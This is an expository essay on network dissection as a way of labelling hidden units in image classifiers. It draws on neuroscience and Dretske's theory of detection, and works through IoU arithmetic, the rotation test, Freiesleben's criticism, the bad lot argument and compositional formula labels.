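# Network dissection and activation maximization as tests of what a hidden unit detects

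## What it means to call a hidden unit a detector

Network dissection and activation maximization are two procedures for finding out what a single part of an artificial neural network detects. An image enters the network as a grid of pixel values, each layer calculates new numbers from those of the previous layer, and the last layer gives an answer such as "baseball field". Training adjusts the weights, the multipliers in these calculations, until most of the answers are correct, but it produces no description of what the layers between input and output compute. These layers are called hidden layers, and their parts are called hidden units.

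Researchers tend to describe a hidden unit by the inputs that activate it strongly, calling one unit a "lamp detector" and another a "curve detector". Anyone can assign these detector labels after glancing at a few pictures, but network dissection and activation maximization tie them to a measurement. Network dissection labels a unit with the annotated concept that best overlaps its strong responses. Activation maximization searches for an input that makes the unit's response as large as possible. How we interpret either result depends on what we take "detector" to mean.

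### A unit and its responses

A very small case is enough to fix the vocabulary. Take a grayscale image five pixels wide and five high, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Its three left columns are black and its two right columns white, so every row reads 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. Now take a filter, a three-by-three grid of weights, with −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and +1 in the right. Lay the filter over a patch of the image, multiply each pixel by the weight that covers it, and add up the nine products. Then slide the filter along by one pixel and do it again. In symbols, the response at row $i$ and column $j$ is

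$$a_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ b + \sum_{u=0}^{2}\sum_{v=0}^{2} w_{uv}\,x_{i+u,\,j+v}\Big)$$

where $x$ holds the pixels, $w$ the weights, and $b$ is a constant, here zero. The maximum replaces negative totals with zero, a common step in image networks.

The filter fits into nine positions on this image, three across and three down, so it produces a three-by-three grid of responses, in which each row is 0, 3, 3. The unit responds where black on the left meets white on the right. If the image is mirrored, so that white is on the left, or is uniformly gray, all nine responses are zero. The grid of responses is the unit's activation map. A response's receptive field is the patch of the input that can affect it, here three pixels by three. If a second layer applies another three-by-three filter to this activation map, its single response depends on all twenty-five pixels of the image. Receptive fields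 therefore grow with depth, and because a filter in a later layer usually combines the maps of many earlier units, a deep unit can respond to a shape far more complicated than an edge.

Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, examines a unit of this deeper kind, unit 208 in a late layer of a VGG-16 network trained to classify photographs by the type of place they show. On a picture of two baseball players, the unit's activation map is strongest over their upper bodies. Across many pictures, the unit responds strongly to people in hats, whatever the pose, setting or type of hat, and only weakly to people without them. This pattern emerged even though the network was trained to name places. A chart elsewhere in the thesis labels what is apparently the same unit "person top".

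A unit can be any direction in a layer's activation space, not only a channel that the network's designer built in. At each location of an image, a layer of $n$ channels produces a vector $\mathbf{a}$ of $n$ numbers. A direction is a fixed list of $n$ weights $\mathbf{d}$, and the weighted sum $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{a}$ is again a single number per location. A single channel is the direction with a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. Sparse autoencoders supply many directions at once. They are auxiliary networks that researchers train to rebuild a layer's activations from a large stock of learned directions, using only a few for any one input. Each learned direction, usually called a feature, has its own scalar response, and people label features much as they label channels. The word "unit" covers all of these because one can ask what each one's response is associated with.

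### Where detector talk comes from

The habit of calling a unit a detector comes from neuroscience. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues analyzed the activity of single fibers in a frog's optic nerve. Each fiber connects to many light-sensitive cells across a sizable area of the retina, which is the biological counterpart of the three-by-three patch above. The researchers first looked for the kind of stimulus that caused the largest activity in a fiber, then for the aspect of that stimulus that excited the fiber, where varying everything else made little difference. They sorted the fibers into four types and found that the fibers mostly responded to the pattern of local variation in the light rather than to its intensity.

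They named one type "convexity detectors", though they admitted being tempted to call them "bug perceivers". The web page *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces their reasons. A fiber of this type responds best when a dark object smaller than its receptive field enters the field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. The response doesn't change if the lighting changes or if the background, such as a picture of grass and flowers, moves. The background alone, moving or still, produces no response. They also considered the animal's habits. Heeger, in *Perception Lecture Notes*, quotes their remark that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that does not move. So the name "bug perceiver" rested partly on the recordings and partly on what a frog needs its eyes for.

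Horace Barlow, who published a study of the rabbit's retina with two colleagues in 1964, agreed with much of this but objected to the terminology: "we do not feel happy with the names they give their units" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists*, 2014). He still favored single-cell explanations, and in 1972 he proposed what he called a neuron doctrine for perception. Bau summarizes it as the view that every element of human perception corresponds directly to the activity of a few neurons. By then other laboratories had found cells in the visual system that responded to edges at a particular orientation, and others that responded to shapes such as hands. Barlow extrapolated from these cells to everything else that a person can perceive.

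In Lettvin's parable, which people still associate with this idea, a surgeon removes a man's "mother neurons", and the man can no longer describe his mother, though he can still talk about the red dress she wore. Later retellings turned the mother into a grandmother, hence "grandmother cell". The best-known real example dates from 2005, when Quiroga and colleagues recorded a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, her printed name, and pictures of Catwoman, whom she had recently played. According to Bau, most neuroscientists now think that perception depends on large populations of cells working together. He adopts the older single-cell doctrine as a starting hypothesis for artificial networks because an experimenter can record every unit in a network on as many images as she likes, which nobody can do with a brain.

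### The unit and what it is about

"Unit 208 is a hat detector" mentions a unit and hats, two things that are easy to conflate. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* separates them using a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, such as the activation of a unit or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, such as dog heads, curves or fur. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

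The essay criticizes interpretability research for using the word "feature" for both vehicles and content. In a well-known 2020 paper on the circuits inside image networks, Chris Olah and colleagues write of features that weights connect, which puts features inside the network, and elsewhere of neurons that recognize dog-related features, which puts features in the picture. The two usages correspond to different questions. Which layer, and which units in it, respond to fur is a question about vehicles, while whether a unit represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things is a question about content. One could know everything about a unit's place in the network without knowing what it represents.

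A concept's extension also differs from its meaning. The extension is the set of things the concept is true of, and the meaning is, roughly, what a person who understands the concept grasps. The standard philosophical example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which apply to the same animals, as far as anyone knows, but do not mean the same thing. Similarly, if every hat in a collection of photographs is on somebody's head, then "hat" and "hat that someone is wearing" pick out exactly the same pixels, so counting pixels in that collection cannot distinguish the two concepts. A detector label is a word with its ordinary meaning, but a record of when a unit fires is a set of inputs or image regions, which is the kind of thing an extension is.

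### Dretske's three conditions

What would have to be true for a state inside a system to be a detector of something, with the content that the label suggests? The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the most influential answer, chiefly in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. Salay (2011), in *Why Neurons Cannot be Detectors*, sets it out as three conditions, before going on to reject it. An internal state X is a detector of things of kind Y if:

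1. X covaries with Y, so that X is present or absent as members of Y are present or absent.
2. A lawful causal relation lies behind the covariation: members of Y cause X, or are a necessary part of its cause.
3. X has the functional role, within the system in which it arises, of carrying information about whether members of Y are present.

Dretske calls the relation in the first two conditions "indication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, his revised definition is that an event of type R indicates that C obtains if and only if C does obtain and, given certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. Those background conditions can be quite local. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, repeats Dretske's example of a doorbell, which indicates a visitor because it would not ring unless someone was at the door.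 In a neighborhood where animals regularly press the buttons, the same ring does not indicate a visitor.

The third condition, function, rules out the most cases, because indication is everywhere. Lightning requires a large electrical field, so it carries information about one, but, as Salay points out, nobody thinks that lightning represents electrical fields. Function also narrows down what a state is about. The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure, so the tube can be used to measure either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses this case to show how function can settle which of the two the column measures. An instrument gets its function from whoever designs or uses it. For natural systems, Dretske appeals to natural selection and learning, either of which can connect an internal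 state to a movement because the state indicates something that makes the movement worthwhile.

Function also makes error possible. If R indicates C, then C obtains, so an indication cannot be false. But something whose function is to indicate C can fail to do so, and it then misrepresents the world. Without this possibility, we could not call a lamp detector mistaken when it fires at a hat. We would have to say that it detects lamps or hats and that its response was correct.

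Dretske's best-known example is a bacterium. Some aquatic bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets of iron mineral that make them behave much like living compass needles, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006). Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that the Earth's field lines slope downward as they run north in the Northern Hemisphere, so a bacterium that swims north along them heads for the mud. This takes the anaerobic species in Dretske's example away from oxygen-rich water, which kills it, and into sediment that holds little oxygen.

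The first condition holds, because the direction in which the magnetosomes point covaries with the direction of oxygen-poor water. As with the doorbell, it holds only within limits, since in the Southern Hemisphere the way down is toward magnetic south, and the bacteria there swim south. The second condition fits less well than it seems to, because the Earth's field turns the magnets, not the oxygen-poor water, and the field happens to slope toward the sediment. A phrase of Dretske's that Stich quotes is less strict than Salay's wording. It requires only "some condition, lawful or otherwise" that explains why the correlation persists, and the slope of the field is such a condition. On the third condition, Dretske claims that natural selection connected the magnetosomes to the bacterium's means of propulsion because of their link to anaerobic water, and thereby gave them the function of indicating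 where that water lies.

The bacteria will follow a bar magnet held near them upward into water that kills them. If the function of their magnetosomes is to indicate anaerobic water, this is a natural case of misrepresentation. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether that is their function, but the example shows what the third condition is for.

Artiga, in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, reaches a similar view from biology, defining a detector by both the particular kind of input that triggers it and the particular effect it has. His main example is a cricket that bats hunt. The ultrasound of a bat's call moves the cricket's eardrum, and auditory receptors tuned to high frequencies fire. They drive a neuron called AN2, whose firing is necessary and sufficient to make the cricket steer away. Knowing which sounds make AN2 fire gives only the first half of the definition, and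 the steering is the second half.

### Two operational definitions

An operational definition defines a term by a procedure for deciding when it applies. For example, the oldest operational definition of hardness is that one mineral is harder than another if it scratches the other. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in the 1920s that physics should define all its concepts this way. This approach is attractive because two people who disagree about what hardness really is can still agree on the result of the test.

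Network dissection and activation maximization each give an operational definition of "detects". Under network dissection, a unit detects the concept that its strong responses overlap with, while under activation maximization, it detects whatever input activates it most.

A person can apply both definitions to the three-by-three filter by hand. For the first, they mark every place in a set of images where black changes to white from left to right, then measure how well the unit's strong responses line up with those marks. For the second, they find the patch that gives the largest response. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest response is 3, and any patch with a black left column and a white right column produces it, whatever the values of the three middle pixels.

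Network dissection measures something close to Dretske's covariation, over the images the experimenter chose. Activation maximization bears more on his causal condition, because it changes the input and measures how the unit's response changes. Both procedures stop at that response, so neither measures what the response is for, which is Dretske's third condition, or what it brings about, which is the second half of Artiga's account.

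## Labelling a unit by its overlap with annotated concepts

Network dissection compares a unit's strong responses with marks on the images, as in the hand test of the three-by-three filter, but for every unit in a layer and more than a thousand concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Network Dissection* to label units automatically, because earlier techniques produced pictures that somebody still had to interpret. The method treats each unit as a crude segmentation model, a program that outlines the pixels belonging to some concept, and grades its outlines against annotations.

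### The Broden images

The grading requires images with the concepts already marked. Bau and colleagues built a collection of these, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset"), by merging five sets of annotated images. Bau reports that it contains more than 60,000 images, with labels in six categories.

| Category | Labels | Average images per label | Area that a label covers | Example |
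|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | whole image | street |
| Object | 584 | 491 | marked pixels | flower |
| Part | 234 | 854 | marked pixels | headboard |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | marked pixels | metal |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | whole image | swirly |
| Color | 11 | 59,250 | marked pixels | pink |

The color labels came from a program that gave every pixel one of eleven common color names. The five source collections sometimes used different words for the same thing, so the team merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left" and "top", and blocked 29 synonyms as too general, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in its source collection counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

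The category counts in the table add up to 1,376. An extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives a total of 1,197, presumably because some words occur in more than one category.

### From activation map to label

The method runs every Broden image through the network and records each unit's activation map. It needs only this forward pass, so the network undergoes no further training. Suppose the map is 13 by 13, as in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 on which the team ran many of their experiments. Sixty thousand images then yield about ten million responses per unit. For each unit $k$, the method finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of these responses exceed:

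$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Keeping only the top 0.5% of a unit's responses leaves about 50,000, an average of less than one per image. Each unit has its own threshold, so a response counts as strong only relative to that unit's other responses. Even a unit that responds to nothing in particular will therefore have some responses that count as strong.

A 13-by-13 map is much coarser than an annotation that follows individual pixels. The method therefore enlarges the map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation. It places each response at the center of its receptive field and gives the pixels in between a weighted average of the nearest responses. All pixels whose value reaches $T_k$ form the unit's mask, written $M_i$ for image number $i$. The mask is binary, so it doesn't matter how far above the threshold a response lies. The annotation provides a second binary mask, $L_i$,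 which contains the pixels of the same image that show the concept. The overlap score compares the two:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_i |M_i \cap L_i|}{\sum_i |M_i \cup L_i|}$$

The vertical bars denote the number of pixels. If the unit's mask has 10 pixels, the concept has 20, and they share 6, the intersection is 6, the union is 24, and the IoU is 0.25. The formula sums the intersections and unions over all images before dividing, so each unit-concept pair gets one score for the whole dataset. The union includes pixels where the unit fires but the concept is absent, and pixels where the concept is present but the unit stays below its threshold.

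Counting both kinds of mismatch helps to choose between broad and narrow labels. Suppose hats fill 0.5% of all pixels and people, including their hats, fill 5%. A unit's mask also fills 0.5% of all pixels, with 80% of it on hats, 15% on the rest of people's bodies, and 5% elsewhere. Judged only by the share of the mask that falls on the concept, "person" would score higher than "hat", at 95% against 80%. But the IoU is 0.67 for "hat" and only 0.09 for "person", because the mask misses most of the area that people occupy. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) makes the same point with an imaginary neuron that is active only on pets. IoU identifies "pet" as the right label, while neither the share of firings on the concept nor the share of the concept covered by firings does so alone.

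The source collections have different kinds of labels, so an image from the texture collection may show an unlabelled dog. Counting a response to that dog as an error would be unfair. For each concept, the method therefore sums only over images that have at least one label from the same category. The score for "dog" uses images with object labels, and the score for "swirly" uses images with texture labels.

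Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, they label it with the highest-scoring one. To summarize a layer, they count its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts among its units' labels, so ten airplane units add only one to the count.

### What a score of 0.04 means

A unit can track a concept well and still score as low as 0.04, because a mask that contains only 0.5% of the pixels can't overlap much with a concept that is far larger.

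Let $m$ be the fraction of pixels in the unit's mask, $c$ the fraction that show the concept, and $x$ the fraction in both. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{x}{m + c - x}$$

If $m = 0.005$ and a concept fills 5% of the pixels, so $c = 0.05$, the highest possible score is $0.005/0.05 = 0.10$. A unit reaches it by firing only on the concept, which makes $x$ equal to $m$. If the mask fell on pixels at random, 5% of it would land on the concept, and the score would be about 0.005.

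Solving for $x$ at a score of 0.04 gives about 0.0021. That is 42% of the unit's mask and 4% of the concept's area. A unit that barely passes thus has 42% of its firings on the concept, when chance would give 5%, and leaves about 96% of the concept uncovered. The numbers change considerably with the size of the concept:

| Concept's share of pixels | Highest possible IoU | IoU by chance | Share of firings on the concept at IoU 0.04 | Share of the concept covered at IoU 0.04 |
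|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.0008 | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 8% | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.0033 | 12% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.0046 | 42% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.0048 | 81% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.0048 | 100% | 4% |

For any concept larger than the mask, the highest possible score is $m/c$. This maximum equals the 0.04 threshold when the concept covers 12.5% of the pixels, so a larger concept can never pass, even if every strong response falls on it.

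These calculations assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count toward the score. This is a simplification, because the paper sets the threshold using all of Broden but sums only over images labeled for the concept's category. The averages above imply that texture labels apply to at most about 6,600 images, roughly a tenth of the collection. If half of a unit's strong responses fall in those images, its mask covers about 2.5% of their pixels, and the maximum score for a large texture rises fivefold. The table therefore gives only the approximate size of the scores, and the exact limits vary from unit to unit.

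For colors, the simplification makes almost no difference, since every pixel in Broden has a color label. There are eleven colors, so each fills about 9% of the pixels on average. A perfect detector for a color of that size would score about 0.055, and the most common colors may cover too many pixels for even a perfect detector to pass.

This helps to explain an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who varied the fraction of responses that the mask keeps from 0.25% to 4%. With looser thresholds, more units received labels for generic things such as colors and textures. At 0.5%, for example, the best match for one unit is horses and for another is paintings, but at looser thresholds it is "brown" for both. The team concluded that a tight threshold reveals what a unit is finely tuned to. That may be right, but the arithmetic also contributes. If the mask keeps 4% of the pixels instead of 0.5%,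 the highest possible score for a color that fills 9% of all pixels rises from 0.055 to 0.44, so colors can compete for the label. The horse unit's strongest responses line up best with horses, and a larger set of its responses lines up best with brown. The data alone don't determine which match should supply the detector label, so the label depends on the choice of threshold.

### Whether people accept the labels

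Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgment, using AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They started with descriptions from an earlier study, in which three people wrote short phrases for the image patches that activated each unit most. They kept only the units whose descriptions other raters had confirmed, and called these units interpretable. New raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw fifteen images with a unit's most strongly activating regions highlighted, and judged whether a given phrase described most of the highlighted patches. The raters did not know whether a phrase came from a person or from network dissection.

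| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels get better with depth from conv1, the first convolutional layer, to conv5, the last, but remain worse than the human descriptions throughout. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden, whose color and texture labels could describe only a minority of the units there well. The extended paper breaks the results down by category and shows that textures remain a problem even at conv5, where raters accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human ones. For objects in the same layer, the figures were 75% and 90%. Sometimes the two kinds of label described the same patches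 differently. For example, people called one conv4 unit a "windows" detector, while network dissection labeled it "chequered".

So a detector label at conv5 is usually a fair description of what most strongly activates the unit, if people can describe the unit. The percentages leave out the 62 conv5 units that had no confirmed description in the study. The raters also saw only patches from the top of each unit's activation range, the same end that the method uses for scoring. We can't tell from their votes whether the unit responds to most instances of the concept, or what its weaker responses have in common.

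### The rotation test

A skeptic could object that any way of reading numbers off a layer would produce some labels, because the method computes over 300,000 scores (256 units times about 1,200 concepts) and picks the highest for each unit. An influential 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues had also claimed that individual high-level units were no more interpretable than random combinations of units. If so, calling unit 208 a detector would be arbitrary, because a random combination of units in the same layer would deserve a label just as much.

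Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of AlexNet's conv5 layer. They multiplied the layer's vector of 256 numbers at each image location by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$, which rotates it without changing any lengths or angles. Each new "unit" is a random weighted mixture of the old ones, so the directions that the method labels are now arbitrary. The rotation loses no information, because applying its inverse, $Q^{T}$, before the next layer's calculation leaves the network's output unchanged.

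After the rotation, the number of unique detectors was 80% lower. With partial rotations, the count fell as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. They also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation. They froze the lower layers, then reset and retrained the upper ones. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotated layer and 51.9% with the original, so the rotation had made little difference to how useful the layer was.

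This is good evidence that training tends to make individual units match nameable concepts more closely than random directions do. It also shows why a score over the whole dataset is better than looking at a few top images. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a random direction looked highly consistent, and the worse match across the dataset was visible only in the IoU.

The 80% figure is based on the number of concepts that cross the cut-off, and a moderate fall in the scores can push many of them below it. In Bau's later chart of the experiment, the learned units match 72 concepts and the random mixtures match 18, a fall of 75%. The best score shown falls from 0.16, for "road", to 0.09, for "ball pit" and "dotted". The number of object concepts falls most, from 32 to 5, while textures fall from 25 to 10. A random direction can therefore still be labelled a detector, especially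 for a texture. The test compares units only with random directions, so it does not show whether carefully chosen directions would match concepts better than units do.

### Freiesleben's objection

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben argues in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) that the numbers are too weak for the conclusions people draw from them. He points out that even the best example units reach an IoU of only about 30%, and he calls the 0.04 cut-off "surprisingly low" and unexplained. He adds that only a small fraction of the units in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, exceed the cut-off for any concept. Only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any ResNet unit, but up to 37 units match "airplane".

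The complaint about low scores comes partly from misreading the scale, because the highest possible IoU depends on the sizes of the unit's mask and the concept. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.10, and at the cut-off of 0.04, 42% of the unit's firings fall on the concept. Freiesleben's description of the cut-off as "highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases" is therefore inaccurate. With the same mask, a score of 0.30, which is among the best, is possible only for concepts that fill between 0.15% and about 1.7% of the pixels. If the concept fills 1%, 69% of the unit's firings fall on it and cover 35% of it. That is far from perfect, but it is a strong association for a unit that was not trained to find the concept.

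Bau and colleagues answer the charge that the cut-off is arbitrary by saying that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors in every network, but that "relative orderings remain stable". If so, the exact cut-off matters little for judging which network has more detectors, but they give no counts at other cut-offs alongside this claim. The ranking also depends on what one counts. ResNet has the most unique detectors, but Zhou and colleagues report that VGG comes first if one divides by the number of units in the layer. They acknowledge that the plain count may favor large networks.

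However, a stable ranking of networks does little to support the label on a particular unit, and much of Freiesleben's objection still holds here. In the 5% example, a unit that barely passes fires mostly on something other than the concept. The problem is worse for small concepts. If a concept fills 0.5% of the pixels, a unit can pass with 92% of its firings elsewhere. It would still land on the concept fifteen times as often as chance, so the association is real, but a name like "hat detector" would be misleading. A single cut-off of 0.04 treats large and small objects alike, even though the same score means something very different for each.

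Scoring better than chance is also easy, because the chance scores in the table are for a mask scattered over the images at random, and real units never respond that way. Random directions are a more demanding baseline. Any mixture of conv5 units responds to image patches that look somewhat alike, which is why random directions could still match 18 concepts. Compared with them, a score of 0.04 is weak evidence about an individual unit. A score of 0.15 is much stronger, because none of the best random directions in Bau's chart scored above 0.09. Anyone who uses these labels should therefore report the score too, and preferably the two shares behind it.

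The arithmetic is also irrelevant to the 37 airplane units. They may respond to different views or parts of airplanes, or some may be duplicates, but either way the network does not store "airplane" in one place. Bau acknowledges that single neurons do not match human concepts perfectly and claims only that they match much better than arbitrary combinations do. Freiesleben sets a higher standard, under which a unit represents a concept only if it also plays the concept's role in the network's predictions. Overlap scores cannot establish that role, which researchers test by ablation.

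### How researchers use the method now

The 2017 findings cover image networks of that period, most of them trained on ImageNet's objects or Places' scenes. Color and texture detectors dominated the early layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the later ones. Scene classifiers had more unique detectors than object classifiers, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen involves recognizing the things in it. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving image puzzles, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, seemed to reduce the number of detectors considerably, although accuracy hardly changed. The same rankings may not hold for the vision models of 2026, which often have different architectures and training objectives.

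Researchers have kept using the method after those networks fell out of use, but they now often apply it to learned directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, find directions in a layer without concept labels, then use network dissection to name them. They note that the procedure works for any set of directions, but call it a "best-effort approach" and warn that the limits of the annotations may bias the evaluation against directions learned without labels.

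Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to apply the same kind of matching to newer models. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extracts features from DINOv3, a large vision model, and compares them with the annotated concepts in ADE20K, a collection of labeled scenes. On almost all alignment measures, the features matched the concepts better than directions from older techniques such as principal component analysis.

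Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, change the procedure more. They compare features with labels for whole images, and they count a feature as active whenever its response is above zero. They use the F1 score, which is closely related to IoU:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

IoU and F1 always rank labels in the same order on the same data. An IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08.

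Klotz and colleagues also address two of the weaknesses above. They subtract the score of an autoencoder with random weights, because a larger set of features will contain better matches by chance. This has much the same purpose as the rotation test. They also allow several features to match one concept jointly, because a concept such as "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. They don't treat a high matching score as proof that a feature encodes the concept, so they then change one attribute of an image at a time and check whether the matched features respond as expected.

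Other researchers have changed the threshold or how they report the overlap. *CE-FAM* (2025) calculates the IoU of its concept regions at many thresholds and uses the area under the curve, so the result does not depend on a single threshold such as 0.5%. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human outlines with those of segmentation models that accept arbitrary words, and it reports two measures besides the IoU, activation coverage and detection accuracy. In one group of its results, labels based on human annotations average 0.077 on IoU, 0.090 on one of these measures and 0.362 on the other, a difference that the IoU alone does not show. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) breaks the IoU into smaller quantities to find the best label among logical combinations of concepts.

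Other methods also still use Broden as a source of annotated concepts. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes 148 object concepts from it, each appearing in at least 150 images and filling at least 1% of the image, to study how well trained classifiers pick out concepts inside a network. *Hide and Seek* (2026) investigated inconsistent results with a version of Broden repackaged as image crops. A manual inspection found wrong annotations for 27 of that version's 170 concepts, including "clock", "mouth" and "faucet". This finding doesn't show that the original pixel masks contain the same mistakes.

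## How the list of available concepts limits the label

Network dissection takes its labels from a fixed list, so a unit whose right description is missing from the list gets either no label or a wrong one. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the first outcome, writing that a unit that matches a concept "absent in Broden" will not score well. But if a listed concept matches the unit moderately well, the unit can pass the 0.04 cut-off and get the wrong label.

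This may have happened to a conv4 unit in the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained on scenes. Network dissection labeled it "crosswalk", while a person who looked at the image patches that excited it most wrote "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues regard such cases as different descriptions of a visual concept, but a detector of horizontal lines, unlike a crosswalk detector, should also respond to window blinds and staircases. If crosswalks fill few of the pixels, a unit can be labeled a crosswalk detector even if it fires mostly on blinds and stairs. Broden has a texture label "lined", but it doesn't mark the lines in a street photograph.

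### The bad lot argument

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that network dissection is open to a version of the "bad lot" argument. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen directed the original at a common way of reasoning in science, which infers that a theory is probably true because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Applied to a unit, the argument runs as follows:

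1. The evidence is the set of image regions where the unit responds strongly.
2. The available hypotheses all have the form "this unit detects $c$", with one hypothesis for each concept $c$ in the vocabulary.
3. The method selects the hypothesis that fits the evidence best.
4. The best hypothesis in a limited set can still be false, because the true one may not be in the set.
5. So winning the comparison is a reason to believe a label only if we already have reason to think that the right concept is on the list.

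The argument is valid, but its third premise leaves out part of the method. The overlap score measures how well the best-matching concept fits the unit, as well as ranking it against the others. If a unit scores 0.30, whatever it detects must coincide with the labeled concept in much of the probe dataset, which rules out most of the unlisted alternatives. A score of 0.04 rules out far fewer, so the argument is strongest for units that barely pass the threshold.

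Even a high score does not rule out every competing label. For example, Räz suggests that a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. He considers letting people inspect the regions and supply their own concept, which removes the fixed list. But several concepts usually fit the same region, and the one a person thinks of may not be the one the network uses. This is a form of what philosophers call the indeterminacy of reference. A longer list does not solve it, though it can help with the simpler problem of the right word being missing.

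### Logical combinations of concepts

The easiest way to get more labels is to combine the existing ones. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) joined 1,105 basic concepts from Broden with AND, OR and NOT. They labeled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using the same 0.5% threshold and overlap score as network dissection.

If each step adds one concept with AND, OR or AND NOT, there are about 3.7 million formulas with two concepts and roughly $5 \times 10^{34}$ with ten, counting different orders separately. That is too many to score, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. At each step, they extended the ten best formulas with every basic concept, scored the results and kept the best ten, up to a maximum length. Beam search can miss the best formula, because a low-scoring short formula may be the beginning of a high-scoring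 longer one. It can also spend computation on candidates that score too low to be kept. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* includes a faster version that first estimates each candidate's score and skips the exact calculation once the estimates fall below the worst score in the beam.

With single concepts, the mean score was 0.059, so the typical unit was just above the cut-off, where the bad lot argument applies most strongly. With formulas of up to ten concepts, the mean rose to 0.099. For example, the best single label for unit 106 is "bullring", which scores 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, a baseball field, and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings. "Bullring" was therefore clearly a bad guess, and Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects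 sports fields in general, except football fields.

But the rise in the mean score is weak evidence that the formulas are right. The set of formulas with up to ten concepts includes every single concept, so the best score in the larger set can't be lower. It is also easy for an extra concept to raise the score. Suppose a formula has intersection $I$, union $U$ and score $s = I/U$. We add "OR $c$", where $c$ has area $A$ and does not overlap with the formula, and the unit's mask covers a fraction $q$ of $c$. The score rises exactly when

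$$\frac{I + qA}{U + (1-q)A} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \frac{q}{1-q} > s$$

At $s = 0.059$, this requires the unit to cover only 5.6% of the new concept. A unit is unlikely to cover that much of a common concept by chance, since a random mask would cover 0.5%. But for a scene label with only ten images, a strong response that fills 60% of one image is enough. The search tries more than a thousand concepts at each step, so some additions will probably fit by chance.

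By the same calculation, excluding a concept raises the score whenever the unit covers less than $s/(1+s)$ of the area that the exclusion removes. For unit 106, which scores about 0.17, this threshold is roughly 15%. "NOT football field" can therefore raise the score even if the unit fires on some of the excluded football field area.

Mu and Andreas also report that 42% of labels were unique to one unit when they used single concepts, while all were unique at length ten. They take this to show that units are specialized. It may, but with $10^{34}$ formulas available, even two similar units would rarely get the same one. Two better tests would be scoring the formulas on images not used in the search and running the search on random directions.

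Another kind of evidence suggests that some formulas are not accidents. One unit's formula describes water that isn't blue, and the unit contributes to the output "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas colored the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the output of several networks changed to "grotto". They had used the formula to make a correct prediction about a new image, though they chose this example by hand.

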